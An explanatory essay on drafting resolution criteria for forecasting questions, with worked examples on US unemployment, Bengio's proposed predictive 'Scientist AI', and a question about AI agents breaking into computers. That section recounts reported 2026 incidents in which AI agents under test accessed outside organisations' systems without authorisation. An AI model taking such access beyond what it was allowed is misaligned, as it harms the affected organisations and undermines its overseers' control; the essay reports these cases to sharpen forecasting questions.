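# Resolution criteria in forecasting questions: how precisely plain language can fix what is being asked

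## What resolution criteria are and why a predictive AI needs them

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which outcomes resolve a forecasting question as Yes, No or a given value. Resolving a question means declaring its official answer. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets publish the criteria with the question so that people who made different predictions can agree afterwards on who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares the criteria to a legal contract because they fix what everyone is trying to predict and how everyone has agreed to be scored.

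According to the site's guidance for authors, people who read the terms of a question should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether a given outcome satisfies them. "When will the United States collapse?" fails this test because two well-informed people could look at the country in 2050 and disagree about whether it had collapsed. A question about the United States' score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 passes, although it is narrower.

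### The parts of a question

Most of the parts appear in a few lines of *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025), a question on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. The title is the question itself. The background gives context, in this case that the rate had risen to 4.6% in November 2025, the highest since September 2021. Under the criteria, the answer is the official civilian unemployment rate for September 2026. The criteria also name a resolution source, the publication or dataset that serves as evidence. Here it is the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure as it first appears in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The site takes no more forecasts after the closing date, which is given as 30 September 2026 in the text and as 07:01 UTC on 1 October in the header, a minute past midnight in California.

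The remaining part is the resolver, which applies the criteria and declares the answer. It can be a person, a panel, a group of voters or a program. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question, though for some important questions they follow the decision of an outside person or group named in the criteria.

The background and the closing date are easy to misjudge. Metaculus resolves a question by its criteria, which override the background where the two conflict, so someone who forecasts from the title and background alone may be answering a different question. The closing date can be far from the resolution date. Metaculus' *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022) opened in July 2022, closes on the first day of 2027 and is scheduled to resolve in January 2028, so nobody can revise a forecast during the year in question.

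### From an answer to a score

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. After a question resolves, the site scores each forecaster on their probabilities.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. That sum is $1 under Kalshi's *U3*, the rules for the unemployment contract on a US exchange. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain on average, before fees, by buying at any price below 70 cents, so people read the price as a rough probability.

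A common measure of how good a probability was is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability of Yes and *o* is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. A forecast of 70% on a question that resolves Yes scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the question resolved No, the same forecast would have scored 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some sites add the squared error on No as well, which doubles every figure.) For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives its own weighted forecast an average of 0.107, about what one would get by putting 67% on the correct answer every time.

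The forecaster supplies the probability *p*, and the resolver supplies the outcome *o*. Suppose a question has two reasonable interpretations, or readings, and the facts make it true on the first and false on the second. A forecaster at 70% then gets 0.09 if the resolver adopts the first reading and 0.49 if the resolver adopts the second, despite knowing the same things about the world in both cases. Metaculus considers this unfair, because someone gets a poor score through no fault of their own, and also a loss of information, because the combined forecast averages answers to two different questions.

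### One question in three forms

Suppose someone asks, late in 2026:

> Will US unemployment be high next year?

This question is fine between friends, but nearly every word is too open to interpretation to score. "Unemployment" might mean the number of people out of work or their share of the labour force, and the Bureau also publishes wider measures that include people who have given up looking for work. "High" needs a comparison. The rate had fallen to 4% in November 2026, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. A return to the 4.6% of a year earlier would look high to someone who had followed the recent figures, but low to someone thinking of the double-digit rates of spring 2020.

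"Next year" could mean any single month of the year or the average for the whole year. Suppose "high" means 5.0% or more, and the unemployment rate in 2027 is 5.1% in August and 4.4% in every other month. If one month is enough, the answer is Yes. If the average counts, the answer is No, because the average is 4.46%. Real questions have used both readings. The Metaculus question asks for the annual rate, while under the rules of the prediction market Polymarket, as copied in Struct's *How high will US unemployment go in 2026*, any single month can decide the answer.

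The question's resolution criteria might define the publication date as the one in the Bureau's schedule that Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists.

> This question resolves Yes if the seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate (U-3) for June 2027 is 5.0% or higher in the Employment Situation release that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has scheduled for July 2, 2027. Otherwise it resolves No.

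Much of the precision here comes from the label U-3, which already has a definition, so the question writer did not have to write one. FRED's *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)* defines it as unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, counting only those aged 16 and over who live in the 50 states or the District of Columbia, are not in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and are not on active duty in the armed forces. The figure comes from a monthly household survey with its own procedures. If a question depends on a word for which no agency keeps such a definition, the question writer has to supply one.

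Small differences in wording can also change how a question resolves. Kalshi's *Unemployment in January 2026?* (2026) offered a series of contracts, each of which paid if the rate came in "above" a given level. The rate was 4.3%, so the contract for "above 4.2%" resolved Yes and the one for "above 4.3%" resolved No. Polymarket's wording is "greater than or equal to", so a rate of 4.3% would meet a 4.3% threshold there. A trader who assumed both markets used the same rule could predict the rate exactly and still lose money.

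The criteria still need a clause for a figure that the Bureau publishes late, revises or, as for October 2025, never produces. A larger gap lies between the criteria and the intent, meaning what the author wanted to find out. If the rate stood at 5.6% in March 2027 and fell to 4.9% by June, the question would resolve No and no one could reasonably object. Yet most people who asked whether unemployment would be high that year would say that it had been. This is an unnoticed mismatch, in which a question resolves without dispute but measures something other than what its author intended. It is a different defect from having two readings, and it can grow as the wording gets tighter, because each added detail (June, 5.0, the first release) is another place where the criteria can diverge from the intent.

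The third form is a formal query, written in a language with fixed rules of meaning so that a program can compute the answer from data. LNS14000000 is the Bureau's code for the series.

`value("LNS14000000", "2027-06") >= 5.0`

Once the data contain a number for that month, every correct program returns the same answer, and no resolver has to interpret anything. But the query does not specify when to run it, which can affect the answer because the Bureau sometimes changes a figure in its database without reissuing the release. If the entry is a dash, as it is for October 2025, the result depends on how the programmer chose to treat a missing value. The query also keeps any mismatch between the criteria and the intent. For example, if the rate were 5.6% in March and 4.9% in June, the program would return No without indicating a problem.

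For this question, then, turning free text into criteria supplied nearly all of the precision, and turning the criteria into code added little. But few subjects are as easy to specify precisely as unemployment, which an agency measures every month, to one decimal place, under a published definition. Data on whether a country has collapsed, or whether one government has recognised another, exist only after someone has interpreted the events and entered a value, which again raises the question of how that person should interpret them. For a large share of what people want to forecast, criteria in ordinary language are the most precise form available.

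### Statements as variables

A predictive AI is a system that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true, without acting on the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for building one, which he calls Scientist AI, and founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to do it. The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). They worry that AI systems trained to imitate people, and then to please evaluators, can pick up goals that no designer specified. They propose training a component, the Predictor, that only estimates probabilities, and keeping the consequences of its answers out of its training altogether so that it has no stake in them. The design is supported by a mathematical argument, but some parts, including the software that would prepare the training data, exist only as a list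 of requirements.

The design begins with a very large set of statements in natural language, mathematics or code. To each statement *s* corresponds a variable *v*ₛ that takes the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues call these statement-variables. A query consists of two expressions built from such statements, a context *x* and a target *y*, and the Predictor *Q* returns a number *Q*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given *x*. The number that it aims at is the Bayesian posterior,

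*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *P*₀ is the prior, a broad assignment of probabilities made before any data came in, and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* observations. The posterior is the prior updated on the data. In the running example, *x* might be a statement of the unemployment rate for November 2026, and *y* the statement that the rate for June 2027 is 5.0% or higher.

Much of what people write is false, so Bengio and colleagues would record most text in the training data as a communication act, of the form "someone claimed *x*", with its source, venue and date. A record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025 can be true even though the claim is false. They would use the plain factual form for direct measurements, proven statements, the outputs of programs, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. The claim *x* becomes such a hypothesis, so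 a user can ask how probable it is rather than how often people say it.

All this works only for statements that are either true or false, which Bengio and colleagues call valid. "Hello!" is not valid, and neither is "Red is the best color", which has the grammar of a factual claim but expresses a taste. Adding context can often make such strings valid, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Someone writing resolution criteria makes a similar change by replacing "unemployment is high" with a sentence about what a named agency reports for a named month.

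In an ordinary statistical model, a variable gets its meaning from the examples that people supply for it. Bengio explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that in the Scientist AI, the meaning comes from the text that describes the variable, though he cannot completely rule out that such meanings drift. If a user submits "US unemployment is high in 2027", the system therefore has only those words from which to work out what is being asked. Suppose it finds two readings equally plausible, and the statement has a probability of 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other. The average, 0.5, is wrong for both readings, and it looks like great uncertainty about the economy when much of the uncertainty is about the word "high".

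If a forecasting question turns out to be badly worded, the platform's resolver can close it afterwards without scoring it, though this is unpopular. A predictive AI in use may have no such opportunity for later review. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability of specific harms from a proposed action and blocks the action when the estimate is too high. The estimate is used immediately, so any ambiguity in the query's use of "harm" is still unresolved when the guardrail allows or blocks the action.

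Their example of a valid statement is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". An experienced writer of forecasting questions would ask whether freezing rain counts, or drizzle too light for any gauge to register, whether Montreal means the city or the whole metropolitan area, and which time zone defines the day. Metaculus assumes UTC if the author names no time zone, so January 1 would begin in Montreal at seven in the evening on December 31. These ambiguities don't matter if it pours all afternoon or stays clear all week, because every reading then gives the same answer. They matter when the weather satisfies one reading but not another. In practice, then, whether an ordinary sentence is "either true or false" depends partly on what happens, and careful wording can shrink the range of outcomes that cause trouble but may not eliminate it.

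The requirement is therefore a matter of degree, and it is partly an empirical question how close ordinary language can come to a statement that must be either true or false and that also expresses what its author meant. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets have been testing this for years, with scores and money that depend on the wording.

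## Writing criteria that decide the outcome

Metaculus has a public guide to writing questions and a checklist for the moderators who approve submissions. Together they form a drafting procedure that would work on most platforms.

### The drafting procedure

The question writer starts by defining terms. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* encourages pedantry because the answer to "will X occur?" often depends on what X means. Sometimes the best definition is a list. RAND, a US research institute with its own forecasting site, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The European Union belongs to the G20 as a body, so a forecaster might have assumed that an attack on Poland's power grid would count. RAND listed the 19 countries that counted and gave Poland as an example of one that did not. A definition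 can also list actions that do not count. For a question about a federal law on self-driving cars, the sample criteria in FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* exclude executive orders, agency rules and state laws.

*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for entries on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes one question more precise in steps. "Will Congress do a good job?" has no threshold. Asking whether its approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026 adds one, but polls differ and there may be none that day. The preferred version uses the first update of the *New York Times* approval tracker after December 1. The question's author still has to check edge cases. A rating of exactly 40% gives No, so it matters whether the tracker rounds to whole numbers, and an update on December 1 itself doesn't count.

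Metaculus asks for absolute dates, with a time zone, because a phrase like "in the next 100 years" will be hard to interpret ten years later. The period the question covers must also appear in the text. Forecasters can't infer it from the resolution date beside the question, which is often only a guess at when staff will be able to resolve it.

The criteria also need a default for when nothing happens or nobody reports it. Under a Polymarket rule, copied in Struct's *Another crypto hack over $100m in 2025*, the answer was Yes if any crypto project or exchange suffered a hack worth at least $100 million between 12:30 p.m. Eastern Time on November 3 and 11:59 p.m. on December 31, 2025, and No otherwise. In a few lines, the rule also named a main source and a fallback. But it set no time for valuing the stolen coins, whose price can move by the hour, and it didn't cover a hack on December 31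 that came to light in January.

Unexpected outcomes are harder to plan for. Metaculus asks question writers to imagine outcomes close to the line and say how each would resolve, then to consider how the criteria would apply if something else happened entirely. Writers can't do the second by listing cases, but the clairvoyance test helps. Metaculus credits it to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The test is whether a clairvoyant who read the question could look into the future and say definitively whether the outcome satisfied the criteria. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because someone who could see everything the AI did might still not know how to tell one kind of goal from another.

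The question text should also stand on its own. Metaculus discourages question writers from making one question depend on another through a link, since forecasters may then miss important terms. Even copying the other question's criteria is better, because forecasters read them again and may find an ambiguity. The title should have the same scope as the criteria, and the dates should agree with it. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the title of *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* covers the period before 2033, but a user asked why the market closed in 2030. The date matched the closing date of the original Metaculus question, so it was not exactly a mistake, but a trader who relied on it could have been forecasting a shorter period.

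Metaculus also rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges the question important enough to justify the effort. Vague terms create work for the administrators, perhaps years later. The limit constrains the evidence a question requires more than the length of its text. A resolver can apply a page of definitions quickly if the answer depends on one published number, whereas a five-word question such as "Did the AI act independently?" could take days of reading. Authors who keep to the limit will therefore prefer outcomes that someone else will have investigated and announced, which some important subjects don't offer. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a category for questions that would take an unreasonable amount of effort to resolve, though it describes the boundary as "fairly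 arbitrary".

### How questions fail

A question can follow most of this advice and still fail. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) divided faulty questions into ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling ones, and noted that a question can be more than one of these.

Gil's example of an ambiguous question is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave its cultured meat away. It was unclear whether the kitchen was a restaurant, whether it was selling anything, and whether "regularly" could describe any stretch before the deadline or only the period leading up to it. An arbiter eventually settled the bet but, according to Gil, was still not certain the decision was right.

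A question is misaligned when its criteria miss what the person asking cared about, even if they are perfectly clear. The exchange Tradesports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the contract resolved No. Gil argues that this mostly hurt the traders. They seem to have bet on whether there would be a launch, so the price was still informative about launches. Had they foreseen the Department's silence, they would have priced it in, and the price would have been less useful to anyone who wanted to know about missiles. Misalignment can also go unnoticed and cause no dispute, as with the unemployment question that missed a peak in March.

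An uncompelling question may have neither of these faults, but too few people care enough to forecast it, as with a question about the exact minute at which the Bureau of Labor Statistics will post its next release. This is mainly a problem on sites such as Metaculus, where people forecast out of interest more than for money.

### An AI break-in, tested on the events of 2026

Suppose someone asks:

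> Will an AI agent break into another organisation's computers without authorisation in 2027?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer. A forecasting question might be meant to find out whether such agents enter other people's systems when nobody told them to. If the question covered 2026, we could test its wording against several events of that year.

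OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, agents the company was testing on cybersecurity tasks got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Australian government announced that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

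Some subjects need to be ruled out before drafting begins. Metaculus generally avoids questions that could reward someone for a harmful act, unless the public interest is clear. People do interfere with outcomes for money. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket question on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, in which someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars to delete tweets. The count fell, and at least one trader made $30,000.

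The unemployment question took its precision from a borrowed definition, and the law already defines unauthorised access. So a first draft might be:

> This question resolves Yes if an AI agent commits an offence of unauthorised access against another organisation in 2027.

This fails on the Hugging Face break-in, at least under British law. As the law firm's analysis in Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains, the offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and apparently no person did. The borrowed definition excludes the very cases that the question is about. A second draft describes the event instead:

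> This question resolves Yes if, in 2027, an AI agent gains access to another organisation's computers without authorisation and without instructions from a person. Otherwise it resolves No.

The word "agent" narrows the subject, whereas RAND's definition of an AI-enabled attack includes AI-generated phishing and so covers human criminals with AI tools. Under the second draft, the Hugging Face break-in looks like a clear Yes, since OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". But the model mainly responsible was an internal one under test, and a question writer could easily have excluded such models. *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, posted on Manifold under the name of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, requires a "deployed" AI system, a high-risk target and an official description of the breach as serious. None of the 2026 events clearly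 meets all of these conditions, which a reader of PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) would find odd. The question therefore needs a clause saying that an agent counts whether it is public or internal, in use or under test. It also needs the words "alone or with other agents", because many agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The same agents got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025; median forecast November 2028) asked about systems "outside its designated environment", so it could have resolved Yes without any outside victim. Specifying "another organisation" avoids this, but that term also needs a definition. Anthropic's tests involved an outside partner's environment, and few people would call it a break-in if an agent only got into a part of the test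 setup that the partner had meant to close off.

Anthropic's cases are harder for the draft to cover. The company had told its models, as an exercise, to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Because a person had told them to break in, the question resolves No under the draft. Changing the clause to "without instructions to break into that organisation's computers" gives Yes, but it also gives Yes when a criminal tells an agent to rob any company with weak passwords, because the criminal didn't name a company. "Without instructions to break into real systems" would exclude the criminal's case, but it would also exclude an agent that a company hires to test its own defences and that then gets into someone else's network. The clause has to mention both that organisation's systems and real systems of the agent's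 choosing. It also needs a line about names, because in one of the tests the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

"Without authorisation" has a similar gap. Anthropic's evaluators had set no limits on where the models could look, which is arguably a form of permission, but the owners of the systems had given none. The question must specify whose permission counts and whether the agent's beliefs matter, because Claude mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. The question is meant to cover what agents do to other people's systems, so the agent's beliefs should not matter, and neither should whether it chose the victim. One of the organisations was a security company that Claude hadn't known existed, whose automatic scanner picked up software Claude had planted for a fictional target. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, so a question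 about break-ins for an AI's own purposes would have resolved No or, more likely, led to a dispute.

The phrase "break into" is ambiguous in the Medicare case. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the entry unauthorised but said that the Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised", so a resolver could quote him for either answer. It is safer to describe what the agent did. According to an email from OpenAI in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent made the server carry out instructions without a private account or password, read internal files and created a small test file. The public could already use the portal for statistics, so the criteria should also state that permission to use one part does not extend to the rest. They also need a rule for failed attempts, because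 the agent had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency.

The date of the breach depends on the time zone. The first of those articles gives June 18, while Information Age later put the breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still the evening of June 18 in UTC. A one-day difference in June doesn't change the answer, but 4 a.m. in Canberra on January 1, 2028 will be 5 p.m. UTC on December 31, 2027, and the answer for an event at that hour would depend on which time zone the question uses.

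News of the breach took about 14 weeks to reach the public, and Anthropic's earliest case, from April, took at least 13. A reporting deadline of March 31, 2028 would allow exactly 13 weeks for a break-in on the last day of 2027, which is too short if it emerges as slowly as the Medicare one. June 30 allows 26. The text can't insist on confirmation from the victim either. Australian government systems had not detected the breach, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third. A public statement from the developer has to be enough, which should also keep most cases within 15 minutes of work. (Whether to ask about an event or about a statement of it is a choice in its own right. An incident database is another option, but the summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is AI-generated.)

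### The final text and the readings it leaves open

The headline has to change as well. "Without authorisation" would also describe a criminal's agent, which the criteria exclude.

> Will an AI agent break into another organisation's computers in 2027 without instructions to do so?
>
> This question resolves Yes if, during 2027 (UTC), an AI agent gains access to another organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission, and no person instructed it to break into that organisation's systems or into real systems of its own choosing. The agent's developer or operator, the affected organisation or a national government must confirm this in a public statement by 23:59 UTC on June 30, 2028. Otherwise the question resolves No.
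>
> Fine print:
>
> - An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer. It counts whether it is public or internal, whether it is in use, in training or under test, and whether it acts alone or with other agents.
> - Gaining access means getting past a restriction and then reading non-public data, changing data or running commands. Failed attempts and reading public pages do not count.
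> - "Another organisation" excludes the agent's developer, its operator and any firm testing it for them.
> - Permission must come from the organisation that controls the system. Permission to use one part does not extend to the rest.
> - An instruction to attack a fictional or simulated target is not an instruction to break into a real system, even if the two share a name.
> - It does not matter whether the agent believed the system was real or chose that organisation as its target.
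> - The statement need not name the organisation or use the words of this question. If it gives a date but no time, that date counts.
> - If these rules do not cover a case, the resolver should consider the question's purpose, which is to find out whether AI agents enter other people's systems when nobody told them to.

With its dates moved back a year, this text gives Yes for Hugging Face, for Anthropic's cases and for Medicare. It still has more than one reading in situations such as these:

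- An agent reads private files that an organisation left online with no password. It is unclear whether it got past a restriction. Claude got in partly through weak passwords and partly through points that required no login, so this is not far-fetched.
- A user tells an agent to get some data "whatever it takes", and it breaks in. The user never asked for a break-in but arguably invited one.
- A person approves each of the agent's steps without understanding them, which might or might not amount to an instruction.
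- A company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems under certain rules, and an agent breaks the rules. The company gave permission, but not for that.
- An agent gets in during December 2026 and is still reading files in January.
- A developer says that its agent "may have" entered a system, and nobody ever says anything firmer.

### What the extra words cost

The final text is a little over 300 words long, compared with 13 for the original question. Most of its clauses come from real incidents that an author writing in 2025 would have had to imagine. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's question was a careful attempt to do so, but its criteria still left it unclear whether the 2026 events counted.

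Forecasters have to read all 300 words, and some won't. Metaculus suggests moving the tedious parts into fine print, which keeps the main text short but puts the rules for close cases where people are least likely to look. Its guide gives no figures on how much of a question people read, so how much this reduces accuracy is a matter of judgement. The headline is also kept short by omitting the need for a public statement, even though a break-in that stays secret resolves No. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) includes that condition in the title, which makes the title more accurate but clumsier.

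Extra clauses can also move the criteria away from the intent. Under the final text, the question resolves Yes if an agent reads one unimportant internal file on a forgotten server. Requiring serious harm would exclude that case, but it might also exclude the Medicare case, since Marles described the impact there as "relatively minor".

Metaculus' checklist has a sensible rule to remove any complicating detail that does not make the question more insightful. Gil adds that ambiguity harms forecasters less when the troublesome case is less likely. By that standard, the time zone stays because it takes one word, and the line about shared names is the first candidate for deletion. The final clause, on the question's purpose, could cover shared names instead. Gil thinks some ambiguity can even help if a trusted arbiter can follow the spirit of the question when a literal reading would give the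 wrong answer. But if the arbiter is hard to predict, people have to forecast the arbiter's decision as well as what the AI agents will do, and some will prefer not to take part. It seems best to write specific rules for the likely cases and leave the unlikely ones to the general clause.

Another way to keep the text short is to ask several narrow questions, as Metaculus advises for themes that fail the clairvoyance test. One question might cover confirmed break-ins at companies and another those at government agencies. Gil warns that this spreads forecasters' attention more thinly. Separate forecasts also don't give the exact chance of at least one break-in. If the forecasts are 30% for a company and 20% for a government agency, that chance could be anywhere between 30% and 50%.

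## Choosing the source that settles the answer

The AI break-in question resolves on a public statement, and the unemployment question on a release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In both, the author cares about something in the world and uses a publication as evidence of it. Other questions are about the publication itself. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* gives an example of each kind. "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about what the World Health Organization does. "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about temperature, and the author names NASA only because it measures temperature well.

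A question about what a source reports can resolve differently from a question about the fact itself when the source is wrong, late or silent. Suppose NASA ranked a year as the warmest, then found an error in its data, and correcting it put the year second. A question about NASA's original ranking would still resolve Yes, but a question about whether the year was actually the warmest should resolve No. Metaculus assumes that a question tracks the "true answer" unless the question's author specifically stresses otherwise.

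Authors can easily leave unclear whether a question is about what an institution does or about a fact the institution reports, because "according to" can introduce either. Metaculus gives the example of "according to the Electoral College" for a question about what an institution does, and "according to the CDC" for a question about how many people died of COVID-19. An author who writes only "according to" leaves the choice to the default.

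By default, if Metaculus administrators judge a source to be "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they try to replace it with a functional equivalent. This works for temperature, which several agencies measure, but no other body's announcement can replace the World Health Organization's. A question's author can override the default by writing that the question resolves as ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it depends only on the named source, whatever others publish. "Inadequate" leaves the most room for judgement, because it lets administrators drop a source that is still publishing, even if forecasters have based their predictions on how that source counts.

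Sources also differ in how much judgement it takes to get an answer from them. A price feed takes the least.

### Prices

A price feed is a stream of prices that a program can read. If a question specifies a feed, a time and a threshold, one number decides the answer and nobody has to interpret it, unless the number is plainly an error. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of lessons from past Polymarket resolutions, gives the example of a feed that briefly shows Bitcoin at $1, which would not count. Someone still has to decide which prices are errors, and that is harder when the price drops 4% and recovers a second later.

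An accurate price can also be a bad basis for settling a bet, because bettors can move it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window was at or above its price at the start. A new window opened every five minutes, day and night. Software settled each contract with a price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

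Someone who held "up" contracts could buy real Bitcoin in the last few seconds, push the price above the threshold and collect the payout. Combining prices from many exchanges gave little protection, because traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on the exchanges close together, so a push on a large exchange also moves the combined price. A small push was often enough, because Bitcoin's price moved by less than 0.07% in a typical window.

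The researchers could not observe traders' intentions, so they looked for signs of such trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They divided each window into ten-second slices and compared the last slice with the earlier ones, both before Polymarket offered any contracts of this kind and after the five-minute contract launched on February 12, 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last slice was about 50% larger, relative to the rest of the window, than it had been before. About a tenth of the price movement in those ten seconds reversed in the next ten, whereas movement caused by real news would have lasted. The share that reversed was about a quarter in the roughly 6% of windows that were still near even odds just before the end.

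Dai and colleagues then labelled as manipulated the tenth of windows with the largest final burst of trading for their size, 1,613 in all. When the market price implied at least a 90% chance for one side with ten seconds to go, the other side won 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a burst went in its favour. On its own, this is weak evidence of manipulation, since sudden news would also produce a burst of trading and an upset, but the reversals count against that explanation. Hedging by dealers doesn't fit well either, because dealers have almost nothing to hedge when a contract is almost certain to pay.

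According to the study, 821 of about 243,000 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over eight weeks and roughly broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated ones. But the researchers selected the 821 partly because each had made at least $2,000 in those windows, so some may just have been lucky, and removing the winners from a group makes the rest look worse.

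A change in the rules provides better evidence. In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The share of 90% favourites that lost after a burst fell from 27% to 2.5%, but this follows almost automatically from the averaging. The bursts also shrank, which is more telling. The excess in the last slice fell from 30% in the 79 days before the change to 13% in the 79 days from August 14, and it was no longer concentrated in the close windows. People seem to have stopped pushing the price once doing so was no longer profitable. A longer window also helped, since the excess was only about 7% for a fifteen-minute contract that settled in the same way.

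The program resolved these windows correctly, reading the right number at the right second and applying the rule. But in windows where someone had pushed the price, the answer depended more on who was willing to spend money in the last ten seconds than on where Bitcoin was heading. The criteria helped cause this unnoticed mismatch by letting people profit from changing the answer.

### Official figures

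An official statistic is usually harder for a trader to influence. It comes with a definition and a method, as the U-3 unemployment rate does, but the agency decides when to publish it and may revise it afterwards. The US Geological Survey routinely revises the earthquake magnitudes it reports, and they can change within hours. According to Polymarket Guide, a Polymarket question on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or above would occur before August 2025 would resolve using the latest figure 24 hours after a qualifying earthquake registered. If the Survey lowered a reported 7.0 to 6.9 after 20 hours, the earthquake wouldn't count, but if it did so after 30 hours, the question might already have resolved Yes.

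The same precedent sets one deadline for the earthquake and a later one for the data. An earthquake on July 31 that was not yet on the Survey's list could still count if it appeared there by the end of August 7. After that date, another credible source could confirm it.

When the rules don't specify a version, Polymarket's resolvers generally prefer final data, partly because early results can change, as when a penalty after a NASCAR motor race alters the finishing order. Metaculus also allows a question to resolve on the first results and again if the final ones differ, which suits elections. Changing a resolution is easier on a site that awards points than on a market, where the winners may already have withdrawn their money. The unemployment question uses the first release, so its answer is early and stable but may be based on a figure that the Bureau later corrects.

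Some figures are never published. According to *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' notice about that autumn's government shutdown, the agency did not collect October 2025 data for the household survey behind the unemployment rate and will not do so retroactively, so there is no rate for that month. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the first time the Labor Department would not publish a monthly unemployment rate.

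Other statistics were late or incomplete. The September employment report came out on November 20, 48 days after its original date. The October payroll figures, which come from a separate survey of employers, were published with November's in December. The Bureau never produced an overall consumer price index for October, so the November release could not give a one-month change. A question about inflation in November could therefore be impossible to resolve even though the Bureau had collected November's prices.

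The effect of the missing October 2025 unemployment rate depended on a question's wording. A question about the October rate had no answer. A question about the highest rate published for any month of 2025 could still be answered, though nobody knows whether October's rate would have been higher. A question about the annual average needed a rule for averaging the other eleven months.

Naming a fallback source might not have helped, since a fallback is only useful if it doesn't depend on the missing data. The Bureau also cancelled the October unemployment figures for individual states, because the models behind them rely mainly on the same household survey. Question writers could not expect the Bureau to suggest a substitute either. It told users that it could not give specific guidance on the gap in the price index.

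The unemployment question for June 2027 could deal with late, revised and missing figures as follows:

> The first published figure counts, even if it is late, and later revisions do not. If the Bureau announces that it will publish no figure for June 2027, or has published none by December 31, 2027, the question uses the first published figure for the next month that has one.

This may move the question from June to July, but the change should matter little to someone who wants to know whether unemployment will be high in 2027. If the question were about the effect of a policy that ended in June, it would be better to close it without scoring the forecasts.

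### Questions that a program can write

Once a statistic is in a database, a program can generate questions about it as well as resolve them. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute for comparing the forecasts of AI models and people, gets many of its questions this way. Its data include economic series from FRED, share prices from Yahoo Finance and counts of events such as riots from ACLED, an organisation that monitors conflict. The program uses a template to turn each series into a question, typically about whether the value on some future date will be higher than it was when forecasts were due. It can generate questions about the same series for dates a week, a month or several years ahead. On the chosen date, the program looks up the values and compares them.

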